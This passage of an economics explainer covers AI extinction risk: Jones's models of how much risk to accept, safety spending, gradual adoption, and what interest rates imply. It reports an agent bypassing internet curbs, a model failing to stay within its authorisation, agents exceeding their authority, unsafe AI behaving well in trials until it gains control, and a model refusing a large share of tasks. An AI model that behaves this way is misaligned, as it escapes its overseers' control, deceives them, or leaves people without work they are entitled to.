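In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long a society should use AI that raises consumption quickly but might kill everyone. The longer it uses the AI, the richer the survivors become and the less likely anyone is to survive. In the basic model, all the growth and risk come at once, and survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. Society should continue as long as

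yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly 6 times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year, using it is worthwhile at first only if the yearly risk of death from AI is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

As people get richer, each additional dollar matters less to them, so they would pay more dollars to stay alive. How fast the multiple rises depends on aversion to uneven consumption, the same quantity that appears in the saving rule. With consumption measured relative to today's,

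value of a year of life = 6 + log(consumption) if aversion is 1

value of a year of life = 7 × consumption − 1 if aversion is 2

With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when the multiple reaches 10. Consumption has to rise about 55-fold to reach that point if aversion is 1, but only 57% if aversion is 2 (7 × 1.57 − 1 = 10).

| Aversion | Years of 10% growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
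|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI in any of these cases. When aversion is 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of rapid growth to none. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody can estimate well without knowing what goals AI systems will pursue.

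Faster growth has less effect than one might expect on how much risk a society would accept. If AI produced growth of 30% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, a society with a risk aversion of 2 would stop using it after about five years and accept a total risk of about 5%.

A risk-neutral decision-maker would continue whenever the growth rate exceeded the yearly risk of extinction, because if the value of additional consumption never fell, a year of life would always be worth just one year's consumption. With 10% growth and a 2% risk, average consumption across all possible outcomes would rise by about 8% a year, but the chance that anyone was still alive after a century would be only 14%. An AI adviser that maximised average payoffs could therefore give disastrous advice even if it understood the risks perfectly. Leading models were more cautious at high stakes, which is mildly reassuring, but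 the largest gamble in that test was over money.

#### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society adopts AI and immediately either survives or dies out. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, assuming that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
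|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If risk aversion is 2, infinite consumption is worth little more than today's consumption, because there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from consuming. By Jones's numbers, the average American already has six sevenths of the maximum. Ordinary growth would eventually provide most of the remaining seventh. After discounting, that growth is worth half of the seventh, so immediate infinite wealth adds only about 7% of the maximum.

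Unlike extra consumption, longer lives do not lose value as people get richer. In the model, halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and, with a risk aversion of 2, raise the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

If society discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk of extinction can exceed 90%. In Jones's example, halving the death rate makes the discounted future worth about 11 times as much, partly because lower mortality lets the population grow faster. He finds a similar effect when the number of births is fixed. If doubling everyone's life expectancy also doubles the population, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

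These high figures apply only if society must choose between using this AI now and going without the medical progress it would bring. If researchers could make the AI safer first, or find the same cures with more limited tools, taking the risk now would look much worse. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better as long as it keeps reducing the risk. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, whereas many people consider extinction worse.

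The model also measures consumption per person, which does not show how consumption is distributed. If the owners of AI kept most of the gains, many people would bear the same risk for a much smaller benefit. Even with equal shares, people might disagree about how much risk to accept, because poorer people gain more satisfaction from each extra dollar and may reasonably accept more risk.

### Paying for safety and adopting gradually

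In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much reducing that risk would be worth. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per American. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

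This is the value of removing the whole risk. If the best available research could remove only a tenth of it, the same reasoning would justify spending 0.5% of GDP a year, or about $150 billion in the United States. Nobody knows how effective such research would be.

Society can also learn about the risk before using AI everywhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be harmful. It finds that adoption should start slowly and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. Jones explains that delay makes sense when the harm would be hard to reverse. According to Ruan's summary, firms tend to adopt too quickly because they don't account for all of the harm. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, since a disaster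 would destroy more.

Suppose a country could use AI in ten industries. If the AI is safe, each industry gains 1 unit a year for ten years. If it is unsafe, each industry that has adopted it permanently loses 50 units. The chance that it is unsafe is 15%.

| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt in all ten industries now | 10 |
| Try one industry for a year, and the trial reveals any danger | 70 |
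| Try one industry for a year, and the trial reveals nothing | 2 |

A trial is very valuable if unsafe AI would fail it. If unsafe AI would behave well until it controlled most of the economy, a trial would only delay the gains, and the country would still adopt the unsafe AI. The case for gradual adoption therefore depends on the question that divides Yudkowsky and Christiano. If trials can't reveal the danger, the country needs other evidence about the AI's goals, or limits on how much of the economy any one system can control.

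### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might reveal what investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expectations of transformative AI should already raise long-term interest rates, whether people expect it to enrich them or kill them. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher rates. Rearranging the saving rule and adding the risk of extinction gives

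real interest rate = discount rate + yearly risk of extinction + aversion × consumption growth

The real rate is the rate after inflation. With a discount rate of 1% and an aversion of 1, the formula gives:

| Expected future | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 3% |
| 10% growth, no risk of extinction | 11% |
| 2% growth, 8% yearly risk of extinction | 11% |

Interest rates could thus signal that investors expect powerful AI, but not whether they expect it to have good goals.

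In 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid real interest rates of about 2% over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from similarly ordinary rates in 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They also found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates, as the formula implies.

Ordinary interest rates are much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of transformative AI than against certainty. If investors were certain that either 10% growth or an 8% yearly risk of extinction would begin in ten years, the formula would give a 30-year rate of 8.3%. If they thought the chance was 20%, the rate would be only 3.6%, compared with 3% if they thought it was zero. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily mask a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

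People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would push interest rates down. A worker with the same preferences who expected consumption to fall by 2% a year would lend even at a real rate of −1%. If the gains from AI went to a few owners, average growth could therefore be high while interest rates stayed low.

Investors could be wrong, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that anyone who knew better could profit by betting against long-term bonds. If the 30-year rate rose from 3% to 4%, a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose about a quarter of its value. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Someone who expects extinction could not collect winnings afterwards, so they would gain mainly by borrowing to spend now. Few people would risk decades of debt on such a forecast, so even well-informed pessimists might have little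 effect on bond prices.

### The cost of unreliable AI today

Unpredictable AI behaviour can slow growth long before it threatens anyone's survival, because developers delay systems they can't trust. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

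Because of the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI held back this more advanced model because, in internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

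OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Even so, on 6 October it released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced by another unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Investors did not seem alarmed. Reuters reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), that the company was seeking funding at a valuation well above March's $852 billion.

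Such pauses would probably have a modest economic cost if they were short. In the substantial scenario described earlier, AI raises American output by 8.3% by 2030. If all those gains arrived three months late, the country would lose a total of about 2% of one year's output, or roughly $1,800 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, a pause would be worth that cost if it reduced each person's risk of death by about 0.02 percentage points. A pause by one company would cost less, because customers could use its competitors' models, but it would also reduce the risk less if those competitors kept going.

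Firms that use AI face a similar choice every day. Suppose an agent saves $50 on each job, but once in a thousand jobs it exceeds its authority and causes $100,000 of damage. The average damage is $100 a job, so the firm would lose money by using it. If a human reviewer costs $30 a job and prevents nine tenths of the damage, the firm gains $10 a job after paying for the review and the remaining damage. An agent with the same skills that reliably stayed within its authority would need no reviewer and would save the full $50, five times as much.

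Making agents more cautious can also be expensive. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, refused to choose in a very large share of their tests. If an agent refuses one job in five, the firm has to employ people who can take over those jobs, often at short notice.
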